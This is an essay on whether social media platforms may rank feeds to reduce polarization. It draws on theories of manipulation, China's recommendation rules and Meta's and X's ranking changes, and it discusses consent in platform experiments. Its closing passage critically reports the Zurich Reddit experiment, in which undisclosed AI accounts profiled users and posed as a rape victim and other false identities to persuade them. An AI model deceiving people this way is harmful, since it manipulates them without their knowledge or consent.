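In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influence by someone who wants a result and doesn't care whether the method shows people any reasons for it. He first called this "carelessness" but later changed the term to "indifference" because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, "careless" suggested laziness, whereas many manipulators plan with great care.

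Klenk mainly argues against the idea that manipulation must be hidden. He imagines Marianne, a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter favours emotive posts and knows that the radicals she follows want to provoke her. She still becomes more resentful of the media and the left. If manipulation had to be hidden, Marianne's knowledge would mean that nobody had manipulated her, and the natural remedy would be to teach users to spot manipulation. Klenk thinks this remedy wrongly puts the burden on users.

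The accounts also differ on how bad manipulation is. Klenk uses the word neutrally, so a mother who promises her son chocolate if he goes to bed is manipulating him, though this may be acceptable. Susser and colleagues think manipulation always damages autonomy, the ability to make decisions for reasons of one's own. Klenk and Hancock reply in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that manipulation can leave a person fully autonomous, so researchers have to test for the damage instead of assuming it.

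Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, denies that manipulation is even typically bad. He argues that people constantly use non-rational influence to calm each other's insecurities and get past awkward moments, and that social life would suffer without it. The same defence could apply to a feed that eased friction between political camps. But a platform would be influencing millions of strangers who can't see how it arranges their feeds, whereas a host who seats two quarrelling guests apart knows them both, and they can change seats.

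### What communicative justice permits

These accounts concern what one party does to another's mind. A platform also decides who gets heard, and the philosopher Seth Lazar has proposed a theory of communicative justice to address that power. He argues that freedom of expression offers little guidance on how to rank posts, because it mostly concerns when to leave speakers alone, and a platform can't avoid intervening. He compares platforms to an authority that designs a community's language and can change it at will. That authority would share responsibility for the abuses its language made possible.

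Lazar argues that platforms should serve interests people have whatever their politics, such as being taken seriously as a speaker, learning about the world, finding others to act with, and being entertained. The most important is what he calls civic robustness, the public's ability to come together and hold the powerful to account. He also argues that whoever uses a platform's power must have a right to it and follow fair procedures, as well as having good aims.

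This permits more than many critics of cohesion ranking would. Lazar thinks that people need enough tolerance and trust to argue about how others use power and to stick to a joint decision, and that platforms should promote both. He rejects the chronological feed as a general solution, although he grants that it has the advantage of not requiring anyone to judge which posts deserve attention. But if tolerance matters because it helps people hold the powerful to account, a platform defeats that purpose when it promotes tolerance by keeping people uninformed, for example by hiding what the police are doing to make a town friendlier.

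Lazar is also wary of expecting people to argue in a particular style, because those who are already privileged will find it easier. This concern applies to rankings that reward posts for reasoning, since a classifier may score an educated resident's complaint above a neighbour's blunter account of the same police search.

His use of "manipulation" raises a problem because he applies it to a platform's contribution to affective polarization, even if the platform didn't intend it. If showing people posts that make them dislike their opponents compromises their agency, then showing them posts that make them like their opponents might too. The best answer is probably that what matters is whether the posts give readers good grounds for the change, whichever direction it goes.

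### Whether the lack of a neutral ranking settles the matter

Ovadya argued that no ranking is neutral. A platform could turn this into a defence of ranking for cohesion:

1. A feed has to put posts in some order.
2. Every order rewards some posts and influences readers.
3. So ranking for cohesion is no worse than ranking for engagement.

The first two steps are right, and they mean that a platform can't present engagement-based ranking as a way of leaving people alone. The third step doesn't follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges (small changes to how people encounter a choice) with the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a crowded subway train. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, and Jones uses this to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse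 what Jones did.

The story shows that deliberate influence needs its own justification, but not that it is worse than careless influence. Another passenger might notice that the crowd is about to push him into a woman with a broken arm, and lean the other way. He also acts deliberately, but nobody would object. We have to look at what a cohesion ranking does, and to whom, to decide which passenger it resembles.

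Being no worse than engagement-based ranking is also a low standard, because a cohesion ranking could improve on it and still manipulate people. In *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*, Klenk argues that software built to maximise a behaviour will show people reasons only when this happens to produce more of the behaviour. He therefore counts feeds that maximise engagement as manipulative. Sunstein also worries about these feeds, because people's unreflective choices can make their lives worse.

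### Attitudes as an aim and as a side effect

Engagement-based ranking may make people dislike their opponents, but that isn't its purpose. A platform that ranks for lower affective polarization is trying to change how citizens feel about each other. One practical reason to treat this differently is that software optimized to change an attitude will use any method that changes it.

Suppose a platform's software tests rankings and keeps the one that makes people warmest towards the other party. One ranking pushes down insults and raises warmth by 1 degree. Another also pushes down accurate reports of misconduct by the other party's politicians, and raises warmth by 2.5 degrees. The software will keep the second. An engagement-based feed might also rank those reports low if they bored people, but it is not optimized to protect anyone's opinion of the other party.

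However, a feed's side effects may not be accidental. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* places recommender systems, the software behind feeds, among the sources of influence that is non-accidental even if nobody intends it. A company that knows its feed makes people angrier and leaves it unchanged is choosing to allow that effect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an algorithm that tries different content and notifications and keeps whatever increases a targeted behaviour. It might settle on methods that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One possible view is that the algorithm can't manipulate anyone because it has no intentions. Another is that it manipulates people if its designers took too little care to prevent it from doing so. The second view is better for judging platforms, because the first would let a company escape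 blame by handing its decisions to software.

So aiming at attitudes isn't always worse than affecting them as a side effect, but it calls for an extra safeguard. A designer can choose a rule for reasons that concern the posts, such as that insults drive people out of an argument, and use the feeling thermometer only to check the result. The five rankings that Stray and colleagues tested had formulas, prompts or selection rules that a person could read and object to. Picking the best of five such rankings by its effect on attitudes carries a little of the risk in the example above, and letting software pick from thousands of variations that nobody has read carries much more.

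### Five tests of a ranking

Philosophers haven't agreed on a definition, but a designer can draw practical tests from the rival accounts without waiting for them to do so.

The first test is whether a ranking would still work, and people would still accept it, if a notice above the feed explained what the platform moves up or down, who decided this and why. This test follows from the idea of manipulation as hidden influence. Susser and colleagues say that people need all of this information, because just knowing that somebody is trying to influence them won't cancel the effect. But Marianne understood roughly how her feed worked and it still affected her, so a ranking can pass this test and still manipulate people.

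A second test is whether the ranking works through information or through mood. Klenk borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which someone selling a house bakes cookies before a viewing. The smell makes buyers feel better about the house without giving them any information about it. A feed could do the same by putting a video of puppies above every post from the other party. Another feed might show readers a survey of what the other party's voters believe. Both feeds might raise warmth toward that party by 2 degrees, but only the survey gives readers a reason to feel warmer.

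This doesn't rule out emotion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, graphic warnings about smoking don't seem manipulative, even if they contain no new information. A film about being stopped and searched may likewise help viewers grasp something they already knew as a statistic. Noggle's account suggests that a designer should check whether the feeling suits the facts.

Because Lazar's theory requires platforms to treat people as equals, a ranking should also treat political sides alike, applying the same rule to each with the same rate of mistakes. A ranking fails this test if its classifier wrongly flags 40 of every 1,000 harmless posts by one party's supporters and 10 of every 1,000 by the other's. But if one side does post twice as many threats, a fair rule will push down twice as many of its posts.

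Users should also be able to leave, but closing an account is often a poor way to do it. Many people stay on social media because their friends do. Sunstein describes research in which students wanted something like $50 or $100 to stay off it for a month, but said they would pay to be off it if everyone else in their group was off it too. Being able to switch to another ranking within the same app gives users a better choice, but it only helps them as readers. If their posts rank low in other people's feeds, they can't change those people's settings.

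The fifth test is whose interest the ranking serves. Susser and colleagues see no reason to believe that online manipulators have our interests at heart, but they think well-meant manipulation does harm too, so a good motive wouldn't settle the matter. The test is most useful for deciding how much scrutiny a ranking needs. If the platform's owner or a public official would benefit from less criticism, outsiders should examine very carefully what the new ranking hides.

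### Making society look as it is

A ranking can also mislead people about how hostile others are, so a sixth test is whether it makes society look calmer than it is. Kellogg Insight reports that Brady and colleagues analysed over 20 million Bluesky posts and classified 6% as toxic. Suppose 15% of the posts on one feed are toxic and another feed has none. If readers treat their feed as a representative sample, those on the first will think toxic posts are two and a half times as common as they are, and those on the second will think there aren't any.

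However, 6% of posts is not the same as 6% of people. Imagine a platform with 1,000 users, where the 100 most active write half of all posts. Of the posts by these 100 people, 11% are toxic. Of the posts by the other 900, 1% are. Since each group writes half of the posts, the overall figure is 6%. If a feed gave every person equal weight instead of every post, the figure would be

0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%

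A feed with 6 toxic posts in 100 accurately reflects what circulates on the platform, which is what someone needs to know to judge how much abuse there is. Someone wondering whether their neighbours are hostile needs a feed with 2 in 100, because it better reflects how a typical user behaves. Neither figure covers people who read without posting or don't use the platform at all. A designer who promises a representative feed therefore has to say whether it represents the platform's posts, the people who write them or a wider population.

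A platform should not have to show people insults for the sake of accuracy. A newspaper doesn't print a fair sample of its abusive letters, and few readers infer that nobody sends any. A feed is more likely to mislead, because it looks like a record of what everyone is saying. The platform could hide the insults and still tell users about them with a notice such as "About 6% of posts here last week were toxic. Your feed shows fewer." It would still need to survey users to see whether the notice worked, since people given the engagement-based feed in Brady and colleagues' study misjudged what others thought of toxic posts.

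### Five designs compared

The table applies four of the tests to five designs. It omits whether users can leave and whose interest the ranking serves, because these depend more on who runs the feed than on the design.

| Design | Survives disclosure? | Works through | Treats sides alike? | Picture of society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downranking insults | Probably | Fewer provocations | If error rates match | Calmer than it is, unless the platform publishes the true rate |
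| Correcting the over-representation of extreme accounts | Yes | Better information about what is typical | If the same rule applies to both extremes | Closer to how most users behave |
| Replacing political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes | Probably, if users can decline | True but selected information | Depends on the sources | Exceptions may look typical |
| Hiding a contested topic | No | Ignorance | Rarely, since it helps those who want no change | Calmer than it is |
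| Adjusting posts to a detected mood | Rarely | Mood | Very hard to check | Varies with the user's mood |

Accounts of manipulation differ on downranking insults. Susser and colleagues consider whether a nudge exploits a weakness or tries to correct it. Insults exploit people's readiness to notice threats, so downranking them probably isn't manipulation on this view, even if the platform doesn't announce it. On Noggle's account, downranking insults is harmless if it prevents contempt that the facts don't warrant, but not if the designer intends readers to believe that nobody is hostile.

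For Klenk, whether a ranking rule manipulates people depends on why the designer chose it. Two platforms could run identical code, one to help users follow each other's arguments and the other only to raise a warmth score, and only the second would be manipulating people. His account is hard for outsiders to apply because they would need internal documents to learn the designer's reason. Some insults also tell people something important. It is useful for voters to know that their senator insults people, so a platform that demotes insults should exempt politicians' own posts.

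Correcting the over-representation of extreme accounts does best on these tests, because it can give people more accurate beliefs about each other. Brady told Kellogg Insight that his team made no top-down decision about content and that the aim was "representativeness". The main danger is to new movements. The first residents to complain about a police unit may be a few people who post constantly and make demands that sound extreme to everyone else. On Lazar's theory, making them less visible would be a serious harm, because people with a shared grievance have to be able to find each other. A designer could reduce the danger by limiting how often one account appears in a feed, without ranking it lower for its opinions.

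Posts that challenge stereotypes can mislead people even if each one is true. Suppose 30% of Republicans in a state want more solar power, and a Democratic reader guesses 10%. A few posts by such Republicans might raise the guess to 30%. If the feed keeps showing them and the guess reaches 60%, the reader's error has grown from 20 points to 30. The designer should survey readers' beliefs and show fewer of these posts once the average guess is about right. Adding these posts to the feed would also be better than replacing other posts with them, since readers may have chosen to follow the accounts whose posts disappear.

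Hiding a contested topic is the clearest failure among the designs that treat all users the same. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) quotes the political theorist Keith Dowding as saying that restricting or affecting the information people receive is the form of manipulation most discussed in the literature. Noggle also separates tactics that work on people's minds from those that change their situation, such as a party redrawing electoral districts in its own favour.

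Hiding a topic can mislead people about what others think and make it harder for them to organise. Suppose 400 residents object to the police budget, but their feeds show nothing about it before the council votes. They still object, but each may think that few others care, and they have no easy way to organise, so they stay at home. If the platform announced that it was hiding posts about the budget until after the vote, people would go looking for them. A knitting forum that bans politics is different, because members know the rule and can argue elsewhere. Muting a topic is also different, because users decide for themselves to do it.

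Adjusting posts to a user's mood is technically plausible. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report that internal Facebook documents described the company's ability to detect when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements. Facebook's experiment on users' emotions is a separate case that mainly raises questions of consent. Susser and colleagues would condemn a psychiatrist who suspected people of being depressed and advertised to them at the times of day when they felt worst. A platform that waited until users were cheerful to show them their opponents' posts would use the same technique for a better purpose.

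Susser and colleagues would call this manipulation if users didn't know about it, and Klenk would if the platform didn't care whether users had reasons to feel warmer. Sunstein probably would too, since the timing does nothing to help people reflect. A button that lets users ask for lighter posts avoids most of the problem, because users decide when they want cheering up.

On Noggle's account, it is less certain whether a feed that detects anger and tries to calm it is manipulative. Calming someone who is furious about a false rumour may remove an emotion that doesn't suit the facts, but calming someone who is angry about a wrongful arrest that really happened may leave them less angry than they should be. The platform can't tell these cases apart by detecting anger alone. It would also have to know whether the report was true, and if it did, it could show the user the evidence.

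## Calm imposed by governments and platform owners

Governments and platform owners have tried to calm public talk on a far larger scale than any experiment, usually without asking users. China's government has written its aim into law. Meta has itself decided when to turn calming measures on and off, and X's owner has used his own posts to announce changes to the platform.

### China's rules for recommendation software

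China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, which took effect on 1 March 2022, cover personalised feeds, rankings and search filters. Some articles protect users and others specify what services must promote (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022).

Services must tell users clearly how they use recommendation algorithms and publish the algorithms' basic principles and purposes. They must let users turn off recommendations or opt out of personal targeting. Services that can sway public opinion must file a self-assessment with the regulator within ten working days of starting. In an explanation translated by CSIS, an American think tank, the regulator cites worries about algorithmic black boxes, discrimination and "information cocoons", in which people see only what already suits them. Many critics of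 Western platforms have asked for similar protections.

But Article 6 also requires services to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and "vigorously disseminate positive energy", an official phrase for uplifting content that fits the Communist Party's message. Article 11 requires them to display mainstream content on front pages, in lists of popular searches and in pop-up windows. Someone who opts out of personal targeting would still see most of these.

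Article 14 bans services from using algorithms to hide information or manipulate search rankings to influence public opinion. Under the two articles together, a company must steer opinion for the state's purposes but may not do so for its own.

### The campaign against negative emotions

In September 2025 the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, began a two-month campaign against the malicious incitement of negative emotions. According to Newsgd's *China's cyberspace regulator launches campaign targeting malicious incitement of negative sentiments*, the stated aim was a more civil and rational internet. The campaign had four targets:

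- stirring up antagonism between groups, for instance by attaching stigma to a region or gender
- spreading fear, including through fake disaster reports and forged government announcements
- encouraging online violence and hostility
- "excessive" pessimism, such as claims that hard work or education is useless.

The regulator had real abuses to deal with. Global Voices' *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online* (2025) mentions that a Chinese news outlet exposed an organised cyberbullying industry that summer. Many Western platforms also ban posting people's home addresses and footage of animal abuse. The fourth target is different, because a graduate who says her degree was useless may be describing her life accurately.

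On the first day, the education influencer Zhang Xuefeng, who had 65 million followers, lost access to all his accounts. The authorities gave no reason, but in *Beijing's War on 'Negative Energy'*, Wang (2025) suggests that the most likely cause was his frequent talk of how hard it is for graduates to find jobs. His accounts came back a month later, again without explanation, and in his first livestream he said that graduates in any subject could find satisfying work. Hu Chenfeng, a commentator with over 10 million followers who often contrasted poorer nationalists with liberal city dwellers, also disappeared from every platform on the first day.

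Wang argues that the criteria were so vague that platforms played it safe by throttling or deleting posts indiscriminately. The regulator had announced penalties against three popular platforms earlier that month, so they had reason to be nervous (The Jakarta Post, 2025). David Bandurski of the China Media Project objects to the use of one "special action" after another instead of consistent, transparent rules. He thinks the purpose is to make editors and platforms afraid of crossing limits they can't see.

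Global Voices reports that major platforms also promoted stories of young people staying optimistic in low-paid jobs, while creators associated with "lying flat", or opting out of the race for success, vanished. Someone who saw only the resulting feed might conclude that fewer people were struggling. Simon Luo, a social scientist quoted in NTU's *In China, expressing overly negative emotions on social media* (2025), said that such campaigns can hardly remove the social roots of a problem.

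### From gender antagonism to company results

After the two-month campaign ended, a month-long campaign in February 2026 again covered negative emotions. Jiang (2026), in *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation*, reports that it targeted content that fuelled gender antagonism or amplified "marriage fears" and "childbearing anxiety". China's government wants more births, so this category could easily include a woman's explanation of why she doesn't want children.

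Another campaign protected companies. Zhang's *整治恶意炒作涉企信息* (2026) reports that by September, authorities and platforms had removed over 1.56 million items and acted against more than 26,000 accounts. Some of the published cases describe extortion, with account holders demanding payment to delete false stories. Others look more like criticism. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *清朗·优化营商网络环境* (2026) lists two accounts that platforms closed for distorting companies' strategies, hyping their revenue figures and "maliciously" talking down their prospects around stock-market listings and financial results. The notice doesn't quote the posts, so readers can't judge whether they were false or just pessimistic. Zhang's list also includes accounts closed for running down products and setting groups of consumers against each other, which shows a rule against group hostility being used to protect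 a manufacturer's reputation.

Local offices enforce the same policy. In November, Nanchang Daily's *坚决整治各类网络乱象* (2026) described seven linked accounts whose operator sold products online and made street speeches against bride prices, the payments a groom's family makes to the bride's. The city's internet office said he used false stories to set men and women against each other for profit. Platforms emptied the accounts, temporarily muted them and stopped them earning money. Bride prices are a legitimate subject of public argument, though he may well have been a cynical salesman.

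*PRC Net Censors Took Down 828 Million Items* (Cowhig, 2026) translates an article in which the regulator's director, Zhuang Rongwen, gives totals for 2021 to 2025. More than 60 campaigns removed 828 million items and took action against 170 million accounts, which Zhuang says effectively curbed unhealthy trends. Removal counts can't establish this, because people may have become less hostile or may only have stopped writing what they thought.

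Users did gain some control over their feeds in 2026. According to a review by the Cyberspace Administration of China, *源清流清乾坤朗* (2026), major platforms have added "not interested" buttons and tools that assess how narrow a user's feed has become and let the user broaden it with one tap. These tools can only change the mix of content that remains after the removals.

In a November 2025 speech published a year later, Xi Jinping called spreading positive energy "the overriding requirement". He also said, according to the translation by Jia and Liu (2026) in *Xi Jinping on China's internet governance*, that the Party can't hope to govern over the long term unless it meets the challenge of the internet. The Party, which decides how much pessimism is excessive, therefore believes that its hold on power depends on that decision.

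### Meta's emergency measures

Before the 2020 US election, Facebook prepared measures it had developed for countries at risk of violence, such as Sri Lanka and Myanmar. In October 2020, The Wall Street Journal reported that these included slowing the spread of viral posts and lowering the threshold at which software demoted inflammatory posts. Facebook had reason to prepare, since UN investigators had concluded in 2018 that people had found the platform useful for spreading hatred in Myanmar.

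As false claims of election fraud spread after the vote, Facebook gave more weight to an internal score for the quality of news publishers. According to The New York Times, this made outlets such as CNN and NPR more visible and strongly partisan sites on the right and left less visible. Some employees wanted to keep the change, but executives said it had always been temporary. The newspaper also described an earlier test that pushed down posts users would consider "bad for the world". People saw fewer such posts but opened Facebook less often, and the company adopted a weaker version.

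The emergency changes seem to have reduced misinformation in users' feeds, as Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2024. They also pointed out a problem with the experiment in which Guess and colleagues switched some users to a chronological feed. The comparison group had the emergency version of the algorithm for part of that experiment, so the results don't describe Facebook's ordinary feed. The reduction in misinformation doesn't show whether the emergency changes prevented any violence.

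Facebook had lifted some of the measures before a crowd attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and it brought some back that day. Frances Haugen, a former employee who leaked internal documents, accused it of dropping them too soon. Facebook answered that it had kept the measures it needed through February and that the attackers were to blame.

The public knew only part of this at the time. In November 2020, Facebook said it was temporarily ranking election misinformation lower, but it kept the publishers' scores secret. It disclosed more in April 2021, before the verdict in the trial of the police officer who killed George Floyd. It announced that it was treating Minneapolis as a high-risk location and might limit posts that its software identified as likely to break its rules on hate speech, graphic violence or incitement.

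### Meta's retreat from politics and its return

Meta's next change was broader, and no emergency justified it. In January 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, who controls the company, said that users didn't want politics and fighting to take over their experience. Facebook began testing a reduction in political posts the next month and later extended it worldwide. In February 2024 Instagram and Threads stopped recommending political posts from accounts that a user didn't follow, unless the user changed a setting. Meta described political content as including social topics that affect a group of people, so the policy could cover a calm explanation of a housing law as well as an insult to a senator.

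Meta announced these changes on its website, but many Instagram users learned of the setting only when others posted about it weeks later. The best account of the effects on Facebook comes from internal material reported by The Wall Street Journal in 2023. Political content had fallen from about 6% of what people viewed to under 3%. Demoting the whole topic had apparently made the remaining political content worse. In tests of a stronger reduction, views of publishers that Facebook rated highly fell more than views of less trusted ones, complaints about misinformation rose, and users disliked the result.

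Meta reversed the policy on 7 January 2025, in the same announcement that ended its American fact-checking programme. It called its earlier approach blunt and said it would again rank political posts from accounts people follow much like other posts, partly on signals such as likes and views. Zuckerberg had the power to make both decisions, and Meta published no study showing that either improved or worsened people's feelings towards their opponents.

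### X and "unregretted" time

Three days before Meta's reversal, Elon Musk announced a change in the opposite direction. In posts quoted by Social Media Today, he said X was pushing too much negativity, which increased the time people spent there "but not unregretted user time", and promised more informative and entertaining content. MediaPost's *Musk Pushes Positive, Entertaining Content In X Algorithm 'Tweak'* notes that he had asked his followers a week earlier to post more positively, and that his own posts had often stirred up fear.

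The idea behind this is reasonable, because Milli and colleagues had found that users did not particularly want the political tweets Twitter's algorithm chose for them. But Musk didn't say in his announcement how X would measure regret, or whether negativity meant insults, bad news or both.

No published study seems to have measured whether X's feed became less negative as a result. Gauthier and colleagues and Piccardi and colleagues both ran their experiments on X before the announcement. The published code can't show whether the feed changed in this way because it omits the live weights. According to LexisNexis, the company later said it had removed every hand-written feature and most rules of thumb, leaving a Grok-based model to estimate relevance largely from each user's past engagement. Any preference for calmer posts would then have to come from the weights or the model's training.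 Musk called the algorithm "dumb" but said people could at least watch X improve it. Users from across the political spectrum complained that their reach had fallen.

Around New Year 2025, some of Musk's right-wing critics had made a more serious complaint, claiming that they lost reach or paid features after arguing with him. UnHerd reports these claims as theories, and nobody has established that he ordered anything. Musk had said that an account's reach would decline significantly if many more credible, verified subscribers muted or blocked it than liked its posts. Such a rule could reduce his critics' reach without anyone ordering it. For example, if 3,000 of his admirers mute a critic whose posts 500 verified subscribers like, the software may show her posts to fewer people.

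There is stronger evidence that Musk has used ranking to promote himself. Platformer reported in February 2023 that engineers multiplied the score of his posts by 1,000 after one of them drew less attention than a post by President Biden.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who set the goal | Was criticism of the powerful caught? | Did it end? | Could outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules and campaigns | Party leaders and the regulator | Very probably, including criticism of companies | Each campaign ended, but others followed | They could read the rules, but not most of the removed posts |
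| Facebook's emergency measures, 2020 | Company executives | Probably some, along with false claims by a sitting president | Mostly, within months | Partly, through leaks and later research |
| Meta's reduction of political posts | Zuckerberg | Yes, because it covered politics in general | Yes, after about four years | Mostly through leaks |
| X's reduction of negativity | Musk | Critics say so, without proof | No announced end | No, because the live weights are secret |

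China states its goal more openly than the companies do, and it gives users a legal right to an explanation. Neither the openness nor the right has protected people who complain about jobs or bride prices, because the state that grants the right also chooses the goal. Disclosure helps most where someone, such as a court, a competitor or an independent newspaper, can use the information to stop the measure.

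An end date also means less than it seems to if the same authority can restart the measure the next month. Meta completely ended its reduction of political posts, but for the owner's own reasons. In China and at both companies, the people who set the goal also had an interest in what the public said about them.

### When violence is imminent

The best argument for letting governments and platform owners calm feeds is that rumours can get people killed before anyone has checked them. On 29 July 2024 an attacker murdered three girls in Southport, England. False posts described him as a Muslim asylum seeker, and rioters attacked a mosque the next day and hotels housing asylum seekers later that week. Meta did not designate the United Kingdom a high-risk location until 6 August, after most of the violence. The Oversight Board later criticised Meta for acting too slowly.

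Defenders of emergency measures argue that reducing a true post's reach for three days does far less harm than letting a rumour lead to a killing, because the post can regain its reach and the killing can't be undone. They add that asking users to agree first would take too long, and that checking posts one by one can't keep up with a rumour that thousands of people are copying.

Critics answer that emergencies are also when people most need to see what the police and army are doing. Governments may describe a protest as a riot, and classifiers often make more mistakes in the languages of the countries at greatest risk.

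How long the measure lasts therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a city's users write a million posts a day, of which 1,000 encourage violence. At the normal threshold, the software pushes down 400 of these and 100 harmless posts. At an emergency threshold, it pushes down 800 of them and 5,000 harmless posts. The emergency threshold therefore catches 400 more dangerous posts a day, but also pushes down 4,900 more harmless ones. Over three days of likely rioting, about 15,000 more harmless posts would lose reach, which many residents would accept. Over a year the figure would be almost 1.8 million, most of them on days when no attack was imminent.

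Defenders draw their conditions largely from human rights law, which requires a restriction on speech to have a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim, and to be necessary and proportionate. The UN's Rabat Plan of Action, a 2012 guide to when states may punish incitement to hatred, adds six factors: the context, the speaker's standing, their intent, the content, its reach, and how likely and imminent harm is. Its threshold is high because it concerns criminal penalties. Pushing a post down for a few days is milder, but the same factors help distinguish a call to burn down a police station from a video of the shooting that made people angry. In 2021 the Oversight Board told Facebook to write and publish a policy for crises, and Meta adopted a crisis protocol the following year.

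Some critics draw the opposite lesson from 2020 and ask why Facebook turned useful measures off at all. Haugen favours permanent changes that don't depend on what a post says, such as making people copy and paste a post that has already passed through several rounds of sharing. Such a change is easier to defend as a standing rule because it slows a government's rumours as much as its opponents', though it would also slow a true warning about where gunmen are. A lower threshold for treating posts as "inflammatory" is not neutral in this way, so it should lapse after a few days unless someone independent of the company and the government sees fresh evidence that violence is still likely.

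## Getting consent from users and from the public

In an emergency, a platform has no time to ask people first, but it does have time if it wants to rank for cohesion permanently. Whom it should ask depends on whom the ranking affects. The ranking changes which posts readers see and how much reach authors get. Any effect the feed has on politics also extends to citizens who have never used the app.

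### Whose agreement counts

Readers' consent can justify an author's loss of audience only if the readers really chose the change. Suppose that in the town arguing about its police, Dana knowingly switches to a feed that ranks angry posts lower. She stops seeing Omar's posts about how officers searched his son. Her consent covers the change to her own feed. It arguably covers Omar's loss too, because he has no right to her attention and she could have muted him anyway. But if the platform switches 50,000 readers who never notice, Omar loses much of his audience though none of them decided to stop reading him.

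Users can't consent on behalf of other citizens. On the day of the 2010 US elections, Facebook randomly divided 61 million users into three groups. One saw a reminder that it was election day, another saw the reminder with pictures of friends who had voted, and the third saw no reminder. According to *Experiments in Social Media* (2019), the messages produced about 340,000 extra votes, and at least one election that day was decided by a single vote. Facebook may therefore have changed a result, though it wasn't trying to. Even if all 61 million users had consented, the results would also have affected people who didn't use Facebook. A ranking that changes how voters feel about the parties raises the same problem.

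### Facebook's emotion experiment

The best-known dispute over consent concerns a Facebook experiment from January 2012, which Facebook researcher Adam Kramer and two co-authors published in June 2014. Facebook changed the feeds of 689,003 people for one week. For one group, it hid some of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and for another, some that contained negative words. Depending on the person, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden each time the feed loaded. For two control groups, Facebook hid a similar proportion of posts at random.

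The share of positive words people used fell by 0.1 percentage points among those who saw fewer positive posts, and the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points among those who saw fewer negative posts. Participants wrote roughly 200 words each that week, so the larger effect amounts to one fewer positive word for every five people. The researchers concluded from these word counts that emotions spread through the network, but they did not measure participants' moods.

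The paper said that the study was consistent with Facebook's data use policy, and that accepting the policy when opening an account constituted informed consent. But the researchers made this point while explaining that software had counted the words and no researcher had read the posts. This suggests that Facebook respected users' privacy, but it doesn't show that users had agreed to let the company hide their friends' positive posts as an experiment.

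Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* identifies two main objections to Facebook's experiment: participants had consented only to the standard terms of service, and no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the ethics. Two of the study's authors were at Cornell University when it took place, but Cornell decided its review rules didn't apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

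The journal let the paper stand, but its editor-in-chief published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014). He wrote that the US rules on research with human participants, known as the Common Rule, treat informed consent and a chance to opt out as best practice in most cases. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow them, but he was still concerned that its practices might not have been fully consistent with those principles.

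The tiny effect is a reasonable defence against the charge that Facebook harmed people, at least on average, but not against the complaint about consent. The law review essay *Islands of Algorithmic Integrity* separates arguments about what platforms do to users from a moral objection to the relationship itself, which allows one side to manipulate or dominate the other. That objection holds even if users' behaviour doesn't change, just as a landlord who lets himself into a tenant's flat does something wrong even if he moves nothing.

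### Whether a test needs more consent than a product change

Platforms test changes on users all the time. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Informed Consent in Social Media Research* (2014) mentions that Google once ran 41 experiments to find the shade of blue that drew the most clicks. It argues that Facebook was criticized because it asked a general scientific question and published the answer, and that it would have avoided the controversy if it had wanted the results only for itself. Such criticism gives companies a reason to keep testing but stop publishing the results.

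The ethicist Michelle Meyer responded to the critics that July, according to Relias Media's *Special Report*. The general argument for treating tests leniently is that a platform may change its feed for everyone without asking, and trying the change on a small group first exposes fewer people to risk and lets the company learn whether it does harm. Suppose a new ranking would upset 1% of users. Launching it for 10 million people would upset 100,000 of them, while testing it on 100,000 people and then dropping it would upset 1,000. By this reasoning, it would be strange to require consent for the test but not for the launch. In experiments published in 2019, Meyer and colleagues found that people often disapprove of a randomised comparison between two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone.

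This argument works only for versions of a feed that the platform might actually launch. Facebook was almost certainly not planning a product that hid friends' good news. Piccardi and colleagues also gave some people a worse feed on purpose, with extra hostile posts, but those people had agreed to take part in a study.

It also assumes that the platform may change the feed for everyone without asking. That is plausible for a shade of blue, but much less so for a ranking meant to change how citizens feel about each other. The benefit of testing also depends on who can learn from the results. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes platforms' own experiments as routine but typically undisclosed and impossible for others to reproduce.

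A test and a launch should follow the same consent rule. If a ranking needs users' agreement as a permanent feature, it also needs it as a test, whether or not anyone plans to publish the results.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The next big scandal came from a project about reducing polarization. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to argue with people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers ran the experiment without telling its users or moderators.

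For some replies, a language model first guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. Other models wrote 16 possible replies, and an AI judge chose one to post. The researchers said they checked every comment for harm, but accounts still posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that later became public and found that the AI claimed an identity or experience of its own in 43% of them.

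The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The moderators' announcement, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, says the ethics committee had approved arguments based on values, but the researchers switched to personalised arguments without first consulting the university. The committee had also told them to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding.

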